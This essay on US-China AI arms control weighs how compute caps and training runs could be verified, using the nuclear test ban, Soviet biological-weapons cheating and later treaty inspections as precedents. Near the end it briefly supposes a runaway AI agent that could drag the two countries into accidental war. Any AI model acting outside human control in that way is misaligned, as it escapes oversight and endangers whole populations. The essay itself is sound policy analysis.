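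Monitoring would also have to protect secrets. In the Cold War it was mostly the Soviets who refused inspections, because they feared inspectors would be spies. With AI the Americans might object more, since they have more to lose if a Chinese visitor learns how their best models work. A device that reported only the size of a training run would help, if both sides could examine its design and neither could secretly alter it.

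Imperfect checking can be enough. Paul Nitze, who negotiated arms treaties for President Reagan, said checking was good enough if America could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it. Suppose a country has hidden 10,000 H100 chips. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take them about 290 days, so an intelligence service that found the site within six months would be in time. After two more years of better algorithms, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 36 days, so finding the site in six months would be too late.

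### The test ban

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether a ban on nuclear tests could be policed. They reported that about 180 monitoring posts around the world could identify most explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. That autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a treaty.

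The technical agreement soon broke down. Data from American underground tests suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then calculated that a bomb exploded in a big enough cavern might appear up to 300 times smaller than it was. Nobody had dug a cavern for this purpose, but opponents of a ban could now argue that the Soviets might dig one to hide their tests.

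The moratorium lasted nearly three years without a treaty or inspectors. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and over the next two months it exploded dozens of bombs, including the largest ever. Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists in July that tests would resume, so they were preparing while the moratorium was still in force. The Soviet Union wasn't breaking a formal promise, because Eisenhower had announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to test again. Even so, the Americans were caught unprepared. An AI moratorium could end the same way, with one side's data centres and training plans ready while the other's engineers are working on something else.

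In 1963 the two sides were still arguing about inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets would allow three at most. They got round the problem by banning only the tests that each could detect from outside. The treaty they signed that August prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but still allowed most underground tests, which they couldn't agree how to check.

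The three signatories stopped testing in the open air and radioactive fallout declined, but the arms race continued. President Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff a vigorous programme of underground tests to win their support, and both superpowers exploded hundreds more bombs below ground.

An AI agreement designed the same way would limit the largest data centres and training runs, because those are the easiest to see. This might be a good compromise if the largest runs pose the greatest danger, as open-air tests did with fallout. But training that moved to smaller sites could be just as dangerous, unlike bomb tests that moved underground.

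### The ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, making or keeping such weapons. President Nixon had renounced them three years earlier, so the United States was giving up little that it still wanted. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union then had a veto.

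The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the new work took place in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

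Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head before he too defected, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. They assumed the Americans had hidden their programme more carefully. Inspectors can therefore help the side that is telling the truth by giving its rival a reason to believe it.

Biological weapons are in one way a discouraging precedent for AI, because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons, just as a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that is training a forbidden model. But large AI projects are easier to find, because they need tens of thousands of special chips and a lot of power. The biological weapons case also shows how useful a single informer can be, although it took 17 years for one to appear.

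The United States lived with 17 years of Soviet cheating on biological weapons. It had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and the Soviet programme never gave Moscow a decisive advantage. A government that believed superintelligence would let its rival dominate the world could not be as relaxed about even one year of cheating.

### A small start or a cap?

The two governments could begin with three small commitments: to report incidents, to share methods of testing models, and never to let AI launch a major attack on its own. Each would work without inspectors, for a different reason. Governments would report accidents because they don't want to be bombed over a mistake. They would share tests because both want to know whether a model could help terrorists, although some hacking tests would be too useful to hackers to share. They would keep the third commitment because few leaders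 want a machine to be able to start a war without their approval.

These promises are hard to verify. Neither government can inspect the software in the other's command bunkers, and an incident that a government conceals may never be discovered. But a government would gain little by breaking these promises, so they can last with much weaker checks than a cap would need.

To set a cap, the two countries would have to agree on how much AI each may have and how to check it. If both had to stop at the same level, China would catch up within months, though the United States could still run many more copies of its models. If the agreement froze each country's stock of chips, the United States would keep about 16 times as many as China, and China would almost certainly refuse. Japan accepted an unequal limit in 1922, when it agreed to a smaller battleship fleet than America's, but in 1934 it gave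 notice that it was leaving the treaty. A cap that starts above the level of the best American models would be easier to agree on, because neither country would have to stop at once, but it would let both get closer to the danger.

The case for starting small is that officials who have never worked together won't manage a cap. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make regular contact the priority in their title, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. A Cold War treaty is a good example. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they didn't bring the treaty into force, and the Americans later accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site with their own instruments. Two years later the two governments agreed on detailed rules for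 checking compliance, and the treaty came into force.

The case against small steps is that they may leave the race unchanged. Bessent suggested as much when he told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that America "must stay ahead". His government had tightened its chip restrictions again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of Brookings called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Small steps might even make a cap less likely. After the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, the public worried less about fallout, and the pressure on governments to end all testing faded.

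The critics are right about what the two governments agreed in 2026. It would not delay any training runs, and it would be a mistake to count it as restraint. It is still worth having, because the two countries could go to war by accident over a runaway AI agent whether or not they agree on a cap, and a working telephone line costs almost nothing.

Small steps would do more to make a cap workable if they included practice at checking compliance. Each country could choose one data centre with no secret work in it, let the other's engineers attach their monitors, and then have its own engineers try to cheat. Neither side would have to slow down or agree on a limit first. The experiment could well fail, but both governments would still learn which monitors work, something neither knows at present.
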